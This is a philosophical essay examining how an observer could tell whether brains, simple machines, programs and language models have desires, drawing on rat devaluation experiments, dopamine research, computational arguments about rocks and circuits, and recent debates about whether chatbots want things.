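In Dennett's thought experiment, surgeons wire a single false belief into your brain, that you have an older brother. Someone asks about your family, you mention the brother, and they ask for his name. You might make up the answers, as some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome do, and say that he is Alfonso, a taxi driver who lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. In that case, Dennett says in the Big Think interview, the surgeons must have wired in something that generates many beliefs. Or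 you might wonder why you said you had a brother, since you are an only child. Then the surgeons seem to have given you an odd impulse to utter a sentence rather than a belief.

If surgeons wrote "I drink water" into a rat's brain and the rat took no more interest in water than before, they would not have given it a desire to drink. Whether a pattern in the brain is a desire, and what it is a desire for, depends on which outcome it steers the rat towards, how it combines with what the rat knows, and whether it fades once the rat has drunk. Fodor could accept this, since he holds that a sentence in the brain is a desire only because of its effects. The thought experiment counts against interpreting one pattern in isolation, but it doesn't show that brains contain no representations of goals.

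Even a simple signal is hard to interpret on its own. Spurrett points out that a salt receptor's response depends on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can mean different things at different times.

### Pressing a lever for food that has become worthless

Much of the evidence on what happens when an outcome becomes worthless comes from rats. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson published the first report that this reduces lever pressing, *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let one group eat pellets and injected those rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. A second group had the same pellets and illness, but at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets. When both groups were given the lever again, without pellets, the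 first group pressed less.

Leaving out the pellets was important because, if pressing had still produced food, the rats could have learned during the test that it now led to something nasty. Without food, a rat that pressed only because the sight of the lever triggered the movement would have had no reason to slow down, since pressing had never made it ill. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. On Stalnaker's definition of desire, this is close to the best possible evidence.

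Adams then tested the effect of practice in a 1982 study. One group of rats made 100 rewarded presses and another made 500 before the pellets lost their value. Only the first group pressed less in the test. The second group pressed at the same rate whether or not the pellets had lost their value, as expected of a habit.

But a rat may also keep pressing because it does not yet know that the food has become disgusting. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* with 16 thirsty rats. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half had to pull the chain first. The rats learned their sequence with water as the reward, then had one 30-minute session with a sugar solution instead. Eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after that session. The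 other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar.

In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action, but not the first, less often than the other rats. In another experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the session, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less often too. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the last step before a reward depends on a fairly automatic pull towards it, while earlier steps depend on what the animal has found the reward to be like. An observer who had watched only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the sugar again, could easily have concluded that they were acting out of habit, when in fact they had not yet learned that they disliked the sugar.

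The effect of practice is also less dependable than Adams's result suggests. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many experiments have found that actions do not become habitual even after extensive training. In one experiment in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats pressed a lever for alcohol over at least 100 sessions, and they still pressed less when they had just had some. Over time, some rats became less sensitive to this change in the alcohol's value and others more sensitive.

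Only one study with a similar design has found the effect in people, and nobody has repeated it. Volunteers learned to press keys for two snacks, over one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those with three days' practice kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits, using this method and others. Two later teams also found no effect of longer practice, but most of their volunteers kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after one day's practice. The teams suggested that the task creates habits very quickly.

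In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many of those volunteers still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, so they could have been saving some for later. The researchers repeated the experiment with money, changing one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss. Of 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of practice again made no difference, but this time most students stopped working for the outcome that now lost them money. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

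The test is therefore more informative when an animal slows down than when it carries on. If it slows down, it was probably acting for the sake of the outcome. If it carries on, it may be acting out of habit, may not have noticed the change, or may still want the outcome.

### Wanting and liking

Pleasure-based theories of desire assume that wanting something and enjoying it go together. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think the brain handles them separately. They use "wanting" to mean the pull that a reward, or a sign of it, has on an animal's attention and movement, and "liking" to mean the pleasure of consuming the reward. Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their paws and stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape when the taste is unpleasant.

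In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson reviewed the evidence on dopamine, a chemical messenger that most people then associated with pleasure, and tested rats that had lost most of theirs. The rats still seemed to enjoy tastes. The researchers concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking". In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they add that the systems behind "wanting" are large and robust, while those behind "liking" are small and fragile. They explain addiction as excess "wanting", which can leave someone craving a drug they no longer enjoy.

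Their most striking evidence about "wanting" comes from an experiment by Berridge and another colleague, Mike Robinson, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into rats' mouths. Just before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon began to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

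After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without the squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. They paid no more attention than before to the lever that meant nothing. When their sodium levels had returned to normal, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

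The rats had only ever found the salt disgusting, so they can't have been acting on a memory of enjoying it. An agent that stored only learned estimates of reward, like the one in the grid example, would have kept avoiding the lever until it tried salt again and revised those estimates. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a model that instead recalculates the pull of a cue from what the animal has learned and the current state of its body. The model also covers experiments in which amphetamine, which boosts dopamine, changes the pull of a cue for sugar.

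The rats without dopamine are better evidence than this experiment that "wanting" and "liking" are separate. In this experiment, more than 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws in anticipation shortly before the lever withdrew, so someone who accepts Smithies's theory could say that the rats enjoyed the thought of salt and therefore wanted it.

The rats also had no reason to think that gnawing the metal lever would produce salt, because during training the salt had arrived whatever they did. The lever had become attractive in itself. This shows that the rats' need for sodium had changed what drew them, but to find evidence of a desire for salt in the usual sense, an observer would have to see whether they took a new route to it. That night, the rats drank about 21 millilitres of salt water from a bottle, compared with less than 3 in their normal state, but by then they had tasted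 salt again and found it pleasant.

### Schroeder and the reward system

Schroeder identifies desire with reward-based learning. He argues that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is the one common cause of the things people associate with desire, including action, pleasure and some kinds of attention. Carolyn Morillo had looked at the same system and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she thought dopamine release is itself pleasure.

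The evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors Schroeder's view that the reward system is only a cause of pleasure over Morillo's view that pleasure consists in the system's activity. The reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and stimulating it with drugs or electrodes causes pleasure, but both facts fit either view. Some drugs also produce pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats can enjoy tastes after losing it, which is hard to explain if Morillo is right.

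Berridge and Robinson's review is also a problem for Schroeder, because they concluded that dopamine isn't responsible for learning about rewards either. If they are right, the system Schroeder picked out produces wanting but not the learning that he says wanting consists in. But some dopamine cells fire in a way that closely matches the error signal in reinforcement learning, which is evidence against their conclusion. Neuroscientists have not settled this dispute, and whether desire can be identified with one function of the reward system depends on the result.

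Schroeder can say that the rats' brains in the salt experiment were already disposed to treat salt as a reward. The experiment then need not be another counterexample, even though the rats' behaviour changed before they had learned anything new. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* supports this reply. Tasting salt pushed the activity of dopamine cells below its resting level in rats with normal sodium levels, but in rats short of sodium it caused bursts of activity even larger than those for sugar.

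A different objection, from philosophers such as Michael Bratman, is that people learn what desire is from how it makes them act and feel, not from the theory of reward-based learning. Schroeder replies in effect that desire is a natural kind, like water, whose underlying nature can surprise us. Recordings of dopamine cells could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would make something a desire, not about what the cells do.

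### Byrnes's account

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, also thinks that desires are real parts of the brain's machinery. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he writes that his own desires "correspond to actual things in my brain algorithm", and rejects the idea that he merely behaves as if he had them. On his account, the brain learns a model of the world, uses it to imagine plans, scores each plan by how desirable it is, and carries out the one with the highest score.

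The score comes from two parts of the brain. One, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out knowing very little and learns throughout life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that evolution has largely fixed. An Asterisk article about Byrnes's work discusses how fixed instincts could respond to things that evolution never anticipated, such as making a mistake in front of a famous scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the instinctive part is about to do, and so connect learned ideas to instinctive reactions.

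He gives the example of a plan to eat a salty cracker. A learned circuit predicts that the plan will lead to eating salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which get information about sodium directly from the body, then make the plan more attractive if sodium is low. This would explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats did not need to try the salt again. They had already learned that the lever meant salt, and only the value of salt had to change.

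If Byrnes is right, no single group of cells is the desire for salt. The desire's content, eating salt, depends on learned circuits, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do much to determine whether the animal wants it. A neuroscientist could find the learned circuits and still not know whether the animal was drawn to salt or repelled by it.

The evidence for this account is suggestive. A surprisingly large share of the cell types in a mouse's brain are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a fly seems to have many separate training signals. But the *Asterisk* article, which is sympathetic to the account, says that the details are far from confirmed and that testing them might take years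 of brain mapping.

Byrnes also uses "desire" very broadly, to cover whatever makes an agent choose one option over another. That includes being unable to resist a cigarette and replaying a song stuck in one's head. He regards it as almost true by definition that the brain chooses the more desirable plan, so someone who says they exercised without wanting to must have wanted to on balance. Hardly any choice could count against this claim, so tests of his account must rely mostly on anatomy and interventions on the brain.

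### Decoding and stimulating human brains

Researchers can train classifiers on human brain scans much as they train probes on artificial networks. In 2007, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked volunteers to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers that would appear a few seconds later. A classifier identified their choice from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the wait with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The following year, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues let volunteers press a left or right button whenever they liked. The researchers could predict the choice about 60% of the time from brain activity several seconds before the volunteers were aware of having decided.

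As with probes, accuracy alone doesn't show that the brain uses the patterns the classifier picked up. We also learn little about desire from the results, since hardly anyone cares whether they add or subtract. Ifat Levy and colleagues came closer to detecting desire in 2011, when they scanned people who were only looking at various goods. From activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, they predicted better than chance which goods those people would later choose. This activity is evidence of how much each person valued each item, but not of what they wanted it for, and it might reflect only what Spurrett calls preferences.

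With electrical stimulation, researchers can change brain activity instead of just recording it. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, in patients with epilepsy. Some patients reported an urge to move, and a stronger current at the same spot sometimes produced a movement. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the current reached part of the right parietal cortex, patients said they wanted to move a hand, arm or foot on the left side. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved it, although their muscles had not moved. When the researchers stimulated a premotor area, patients moved but firmly denied it.

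These patients reported a content, such as moving the left hand, and described the urge as their own, so the studies are better evidence about attitude and ownership than any of the decoding experiments. But nobody held the hand down to see whether the patient would try something else, or gave the patient a reason not to move. The urge also served no further purpose, like Radioman's inclination to turn on radios. Since a stronger current made patients wrongly believe that they had moved, a weaker one might have made them wrongly believe that they wanted to, as Ana wrongly believed that she wanted more water.

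### Why neurons are not enough

John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscientists had come to rely too heavily on tools for recording and controlling cells. Switching off a circuit may show that an animal needs it for some behaviour, but not what the circuit contributes. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can take part in several. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want researchers to start with careful behavioural experiments that work out what task the animal is performing and how. They cite the vision scientist David Marr, who said that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

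Parkinson's disease provides an example that bears directly on desire. People with the disease lose dopamine cells and move slowly, but counting the missing cells could not have shown why. In experiments on reaching movements, patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but needed more attempts before they had made enough fast movements. The researchers concluded that the patients were unconsciously less willing to make the effort to move fast, rather than unable to do so or slowing down to stay accurate.

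In the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge used a separate group of rats to measure Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. The salt lever and the sodium shortage together raised Fos by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens. Here too, without the behavioural results, a neuroscientist could have interpreted the increase as a sign of fear of the lever, surprise at seeing it again or a desire for salt.

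Behaviour need not be present every time. Once researchers have established what a pattern of brain activity does in moving animals, they may be able to recognise it in an animal that cannot move. A neuroscientist might one day detect thirst in a completely paralysed patient this way. The inference would be only as reliable as the earlier experiments, and it would assume that the pattern still had the same role in the patient's brain. Researchers would have no earlier experiments to rely on for Strawson's Weather Watchers, which have never behaved in any way.

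## Applying the tests to written symbols and computer hardware

The slip of paper with "I want water" printed on it is as inactive as the Weather Watchers, but nobody suspects it of hidden desires, because nothing happens inside it. The words mean something only because people use English in a certain way and could read them. If everyone who knew English died, the slip would just be paper with marks on it. Philosophers call this derived meaning. Original meaning is the kind a state has whether or not anyone interprets it. For example, a rat's thirst would be for water even if nobody ever studied rats.

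### What the slip lacks

No process uses the words on the slip that reads "I want water", but adding one would not be enough to create a desire. A scanner that files slips alphabetically uses the words to put this one between "I want tea" and "I want wine", and it doesn't want anything. A vending machine that releases a bottle of water whenever someone shows it the slip comes closer, because the words now help to bring about water. But the slip only works like a coin, and the customer is the one who wants the water.

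Suppose an engineer stores the same words in a household robot's goal register, the memory location from which its planning program reads what to achieve. The planner looks the words up in a table and finds the outcome they stand for, a full glass in the robot's gripper. It then finds a tap on its map, and the robot drives there. If the kitchen tap is dry, the robot tries the bathroom tap, and it stops when its sensors detect a full glass.

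The English meaning of the words doesn't affect what the robot does. The engineer could replace them with "X91" in both the register and the table without changing the robot's behavior. If the planner did read its register as an English description of the outcome to achieve, "I want water" would be the wrong entry, because the robot would try to make itself want water.

The robot's goal doesn't need a reader, because it is linked to sensing and acting. If all the people disappeared, the robot would still drive to the tap. Where a state came from is a separate question from whether it needs a reader, so the goal isn't derived just because an engineer put it there. A patient may want to walk more only because a doctor talked them into it, and the desire is still theirs.

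A state's history matters more to philosophers like Millikan and Papineau, who define desires by their biological function. They would ask whether the state exists because states like it have led to water in the past. The robot's register meets that condition only if an engineer's choices can substitute for natural selection.

### The relabelling test

Calling a memory location a "goal register" doesn't show that it contains a goal. Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned other AI researchers about names like this. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question", and GOAL is just as risky a name for a data structure. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that the researcher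 Melanie Mitchell has since listed the lure of such names among common fallacies about AI.

An observer can apply this advice to a whole program by replacing every name in it with a random string. In the grid program, suppose that this leaves three variables called k7, m2 and q9. At the start, k7 is (2, 3), q9 is (6, 3) and m2 is a long list of zeros and ones. The program checks where the marker is after every move. The observer then finds the following:

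- As the marker moves, k7 changes to (3, 3), then (4, 3), while q9 stays the same. The program stops when the two match.
- If the observer changes q9 to (2, 7), the marker heads for that square instead.
- If the observer changes k7 to a false position, the program may make a bad move, but the next check corrects k7. No check ever changes q9.
- If the observer changes some of the zeros in m2 to ones, the marker takes a different route to the same square.

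The program changes k7 to match the marker, and moves the marker to match q9. So k7 has the direction of fit of a belief and q9 has that of a desire, whatever the variables are called. A variable named GOAL might contain only a line of text for the top of the screen. If the observer can delete it without changing any of the program's moves, it isn't the program's goal.

The test also helps with systems that only act as if they had a goal. *For a science of layered mechanisms* distinguishes true goals from pseudo-goals. Engineers design heating systems to waste as little fuel as possible, but this is only a pseudo-goal of the system because nothing in it represents fuel use or compares it with a target. The temperature set on the dial is a true goal by this standard. If every label were removed, an observer could still find the dial setting by changing it and watching the room's temperature,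 but would find no corresponding setting for fuel.

### Software with a place for desires

Some programmers name parts of their software after mental states. The belief-desire-intention design for programs that choose their own actions follows Bratman's theory of how people reason about what to do. A program built this way stores beliefs about the world, desires for outcomes, and intentions, which are desires it has started to carry out. The desires it is actively pursuing are its goals, which must be consistent with one another, as a person's intentions must be.

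The program runs in a loop. It lists the options that recent events have opened up, chooses some to add to its intentions and carries out the next steps. It then checks for new events and drops any intention that has become impossible. Its plans usually come from a library that a programmer wrote in advance.

If a cleaning robot worked this way and all the names were removed, an observer could identify its beliefs as the entries that sensors keep updating. If changing an entry in another store made the robot clean a different room, and the robot used its beliefs to work out how, that store would have the role of Fodor's desire box. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* considers four main views of desire and concludes that there are good reasons to think realistic AI systems can want things for their own sake. This claim doesn't require the systems to have consciousness, emotions or language.

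However, most belief-desire-intention programs do not explicitly represent goals. An event such as dirt on the floor triggers a plan such as vacuuming, and nothing in the program stands for a clean floor. If we ignore the names in the code, this looks more like a habit than a desire. If a chair blocks a cleaning robot's way, the robot will try another route only if its plans include one. The standard design also cannot learn from experience, so the robot will make the same attempt tomorrow.

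### The heater and the cooler

Even with a complete wiring diagram, an observer who has found the part that works as the goal may not know what the goal is. For example, a switch might contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and closes a circuit at 24 degrees. The switch stops a room from getting much hotter than that if it is wired to a cooler, but makes a hot room even hotter if it is wired to a heater. Someone who found two of these switches in a drawer couldn't tell whether they would work together or against each other. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat that uses a single strip to turn on a heater at 70°F and an air conditioner at 74°F.

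An observer still has to find out what the switch is wired to, even if we describe its goal as being only about itself, such as keeping its strip from bending. If the switch controls a heater, closing the circuit makes the strip bend further.

A more sophisticated system's goal depends less on its wiring. Suppose a building's control program predicts the effect of each command, and someone secretly swaps the heater and the cooler. The program sends the command for cooling, detects that the room is getting warmer, revises its predictions and sends the other command. Its goal is still 21 degrees, whereas the same swap would have reversed the switch's effect.

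Computer circuits raise a similar problem. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses a circuit with two inputs, each either 0 or 5 volts. Its output is 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, and OR if the assignment is reversed. Similarly, two computers could be identical inside even though people use one to play chess and the other to predict the stock market.

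Dewhurst concludes that what a computer's states represent is always relative to an outside observer, although the computation itself is not. This seems right for the chess computer if its users alone connect its outputs with a chessboard. Its states then have derived meaning, like the words on the slip. But a cooler cools a room whether or not anyone observes it, so the switch's effect on the temperature is as objective as anything inside the switch. To find out what a system is aiming at, an observer should therefore examine its connections to its surroundings as well as its circuits.

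### Does a rock run a program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle went further and questioned whether there is any fact about which program an object is running. Searle claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If he was right, an observer could find a planner in a wall as easily as in a robot.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument. A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, changing once a minute, so in seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps affecting it. We can call its states in those seven minutes r1 to r7, and count r1, r3, r5 and r7 as state A and r2, r4 and r6 as state B. Under this labelling, the rock also goes through ABABABA. The same method works for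 any machine that takes no inputs.

Chalmers replies that going through the right states once is not enough. To run a program, an object must also be such that it would have followed the program's rules if things had gone differently. Consider a machine with these rules:

| Current state | If no water comes | If water comes |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Stays thirsty and searches | Becomes sated and rests |
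| Sated | Becomes thirsty and searches | Stays sated and rests |

The machine starts thirsty. It gets no water in the first minute, some in the second and none in the third, so its states are thirsty, thirsty, sated, thirsty. An observer could attach the same four labels to the states of a rock next to a water dish. But if the dish had stayed empty in the second minute, the machine would still have been thirsty at the end of that minute. The rock would have been either in the same state as when the dish had water, which the observer labelled "sated", or in a slightly different state with no label.

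Chalmers shows that this reply isn't enough by itself. For machines without inputs, an object can follow all the rules if it contains a clock and a dial. The clock provides a reliable sequence of states, and each dial setting provides a new sequence to match with any states of the machine that haven't come up yet. For machines with inputs, an object can do so if it has a dial, produces the right outputs and records every input.

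This has strange results. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first machine, it also counts as running the second machine's program. Even Block's table of stored conversations might count as running the same program as a person.

Chalmers therefore adds that if a program's states have several parts, the object must have a separate part for each, and these must be able to vary independently. In the household robot, the engineer could change the goal register without changing the map, and the robot would then do whatever its program specifies for that combination. A rock could meet this condition only if every part of it recorded the state of every other part. A rock with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times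 as large after 100 steps.

The relabelling test relies on the same independence, since the observer has to change q9 without changing m2. Chalmers accepts that requiring each part to have its own place may be too strict, because many computers move stored data around in memory. An observer may therefore have to follow the goal from one location to another.

A simpler objection to the rock example is that an observer who finds a planner in a rock has done the planning. Petroncini, in *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, points out that the rule for reading a chip's voltages as zeros and ones is fixed before any program runs, whereas nobody can label the rock's states without already knowing what the program does. According to *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, one could equally well match the steps of any program to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which would only list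 the steps.

An object can still run more than one program. Chalmers agrees, and Shagrir argues that current theories allow a single system to run several complex programs at once. An observer might therefore find two planners with different goals in the same hardware. To find out which one controls a robot's wheels, the observer could change each goal in turn and see where the robot goes.

### Weighing the interpretations

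Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, thinks some arbitrariness remains. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 seems to be adding 1 and 1. But if we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if 0 means 1 and 1 means 0, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. Tomasik would keep all these interpretations and give each a weight. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple and natural, if it reliably fits what the system does, and if it would also have worked for other inputs.

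For example, the weight could halve with each extra bit in the shortest program that translates the system's physical states into steps of the computation. An interpretation that needed ten more bits than another would then have about a thousandth of its weight. Tomasik is interested in emotions, but the same method could apply to desires. An observer would calculate

$$\text{score}(p)=\sum_i w(p,i)\,E\big(c(p,i)\big)$$

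where $p$ is the physical system, $c(p,i)$ is the computation it performs under interpretation $i$, $E$ measures how far that computation amounts to having the desire, and the weights $w$ add up to 1.

Behaviour can make one interpretation much more plausible than the rest. In another of Tomasik's examples, an agent takes the same action three times and receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111. The next three times, it receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and from then on it avoids the action. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the rewards were 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, so the agent gave up the action after receiving its highest rewards. But computers often use a leading 1 to mark negative numbers. On the usual version of that system, the later rewards were −1, −5 and −8, so it makes sense that the agent avoids the action.

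Tomasik points out that if the weights favour simplicity too strongly, the best interpretation of almost anything will be a trivial computation with one or two steps. He adds that if they also reward accurate predictions, then with enough data the best interpretation may be the laws of physics. The observer would then be like Nozick's Martians, able to predict everything perfectly without mentioning desires.

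Tomasik is also reluctant to make the test depend on what would have happened with other inputs. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited time every open system goes through the same steps as a given program does on a given input. If a programmer deleted every part of a conscious program that a particular input doesn't use, the program would still go through essentially the same steps on that input, so it seems odd that the deletion could change what it feels.

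Bishop's objection is stronger for feelings than for desires. If the engineer deleted the parts of the household robot's program that it didn't need today, the robot would drive to the kitchen tap exactly as before, but it could no longer go to the bathroom if the kitchen tap was dry. On the action-based theories, that is a good reason to say it no longer wants water, since wanting something includes being disposed to get it in other ways. The objection matters more to someone who, like Smithies, thinks desire depends on feeling.

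### Wants as physical events

In *Machine wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that wants are physical things or events, not propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. A machine that only performed logic would therefore never want anything. In *Teleology*, McShea imagines a purly logical being that sees a bear charging towards it. The being concludes that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing, because these facts don't imply that it should care. The argument comes from David Hume, who thought that reason could only serve the passions.

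If the household robot's goal register is empty, the robot stays where it is, like the being in the woods, no matter how good its map is. The planner isn't expected to deduce its goal from the map, because the engineer supplies it. The planner works out how to achieve the goal, which is the role Hume gave to reason. The register's contents are also physical, since they are electric charges that help to turn the wheels. McShea's argument therefore excludes programs considered as abstract lists of steps, which have no more desires than the slip of paper does, but it doesn't exclude computers that run them.

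McShea also proposes that every goal-directed system consists of something that moves within a larger field and takes its direction from that field. For example, a ship's sound surrounds a homing torpedo and can steer it back wherever it strays, so the torpedo can recover from errors and reach the ship from many starting points. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) contrasts a mechanical watch, which stays slow once it has lost time, with a modern watch that corrects itself using signals from a phone.

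McShea and Babcock suggest that a want is a similar field in the brain, perhaps of neural activity, that surrounds the mechanisms for thought and movement. Someone walking to the post office may stop to chat with a neighbour or run away from a dog, but the want persists and steers them back. They say this is speculative and there is no positive evidence for it yet.

Even if they are right about brains, the implications for computers are unclear. In 2013, McShea allowed that the containment could in principle be virtual, so an ordinary computer might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants, though there were reasons to think physical containment would work better. McShea and Babcock now say that in a brain the containment "would have to be literal and physical". But they don't require any particular material, and they count self-driving cars guided by signals from cell towers as goal-directed,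 so a robot that followed a radio beacon to a tap should count too.

The grid program is a less clear case because its marker is only virtually inside the grid. The numbers for the marker's position could be stored anywhere on the chip. If a chip designer arranged the memory so that the cells storing the map physically surrounded the ones storing the position, the program would still make the same moves and get the same results on all five interventions. Physical containment therefore seems to be the wrong thing to test for.

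Containment is also too common to be a good test for desire. A ball rolling around in a bowl is inside a gravitational field that directs it to the bottom, and McShea and Babcock say that it "wants" to get there, with quotation marks because a ball is so much simpler than a person. But if there is a ridge in the way, the ball settles in the nearest dip instead of going round it. In *Agency as internal control* (2024), Babcock and McShea say that a goal-directed system is an agent only if it has the right kind of internal hierarchy, which gives it some control over what it does.

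The field also does not determine the goal. The torpedo approaches the ship because of how its steering responds to sound. If an engineer reversed the connections to its rudder, the same sound would make it steer away.

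## Applying the tests to language models

A language model can also print "I want water", but unlike the slip of paper, it contains the process that produced the words. Its neural network takes in a text and calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict vast amounts of text. They then adjust it to give answers that people or other models rate highly, which turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. If they also give it tools, such as a code editor, and let it take many steps in a row, they call it an agent.

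Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails some of its automatic tests. The agent reads the code, lists the steps it will take, edits several files and runs the tests. If some still fail, it tries something else. Such agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is natural to say that the agent wants the tests to pass.

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act to count as having desires. Other philosophers think that the models clearly have desires, or that they clearly don't.

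### Arguments that language models have desires

Cappelen and Dever (*Going Whole Hog*, 2025) start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering a hard question correctly is normally a sign of having understood it and reasoned about it, so we should assume that ChatGPT did both unless there is evidence against it. They argue in the same way that it has beliefs. They then apply Stalnaker's definition of beliefs and desires as the states that jointly produce action, and conclude that a system that acts on its beliefs must have desires too. McCarthy would not have taken that last step, since he thought a machine could have beliefs without wanting anything.

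Some people object that desire requires pleasure and that a language model can't feel pleasure. Cappelen and Dever give three replies. The first is that people often want things without pleasure, like Josh, who wants to run another 50-kilometre race but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. The second is that pleasure may matter only because it motivates, in which case another motivating state would do. The third is that if desire requires pleasure, and ChatGPT has desires, then ChatGPT feels pleasure. This reply will persuade only someone who is already surer that ChatGPT has desires than that it lacks feeling. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) also criticizes Cappelen and Dever for not exploring what a chatbot's intention to communicate could consist in.

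Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a narrower claim, about language agents such as the characters in Smallville. The character planning the Valentine's Day party is disposed to do what would make the party happen, so it has a desire on Stalnaker's theory. Interpretationists can also say it has this desire, because little else would tie together the conversations the character has that day. The characters consult their goals when deciding which new observations deserve attention, which is relevant to Scanlon's account. The exceptions are theories that require conscious feeling, and possibly those that define desire by the details of human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find the first kind implausible because someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still want to do what they did.

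The best candidate for the character's desire is a sentence in its file saying that it desires the party. It is much like the sentence on the slip of paper, except that the language model reads it and plans the day accordingly. It also differs from the household robot's goal register, whose contents an engineer could replace with "X91", because the file works through what its words mean in English. Cappelen and Dever have a good answer to the objection that the file's meaning is therefore only derived. When Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours, her thought is about quarks because she learned the word from other people, but it is still her belief. Borrowing words from a public language doesn't stop a person from having attitudes, so it shouldn't by itself stop a machine.

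Other papers reach similar conclusions by different arguments. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, mostly defend the idea that models pass on meaning from human writing, as a photocopier does. But a model can also invent a name for a new thing, and no human writer gave that name its meaning. The name's meaning would be easy to explain if the model had intentions, and an interpretationist may well say that it does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states, and concludes that many AI systems have desires. The grid program would also have a desire by that definition.

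### Arguments for explaining the desires away

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie denies that ChatGPT 4o has emotions or the beliefs and desires typical of humans. Few people who think it has desires would claim that they are typical of humans.

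A more popular argument against language models having desires is that they just predict the next word. Cappelen and Dever compare this to saying that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. The painting is also a work of art, and describing its pigments doesn't show otherwise. Likewise, predicting tokens is compatible with having desires unless someone shows that the prediction explains everything the desires were supposed to explain. A sceptic could try to show this using Bennett's unity condition, which the thermostat failed. But "it predicts likely tokens" applies equally to all of the coding agent's successes and failures, so it doesn't identify what the agent's edits, searches and test runs have in common.

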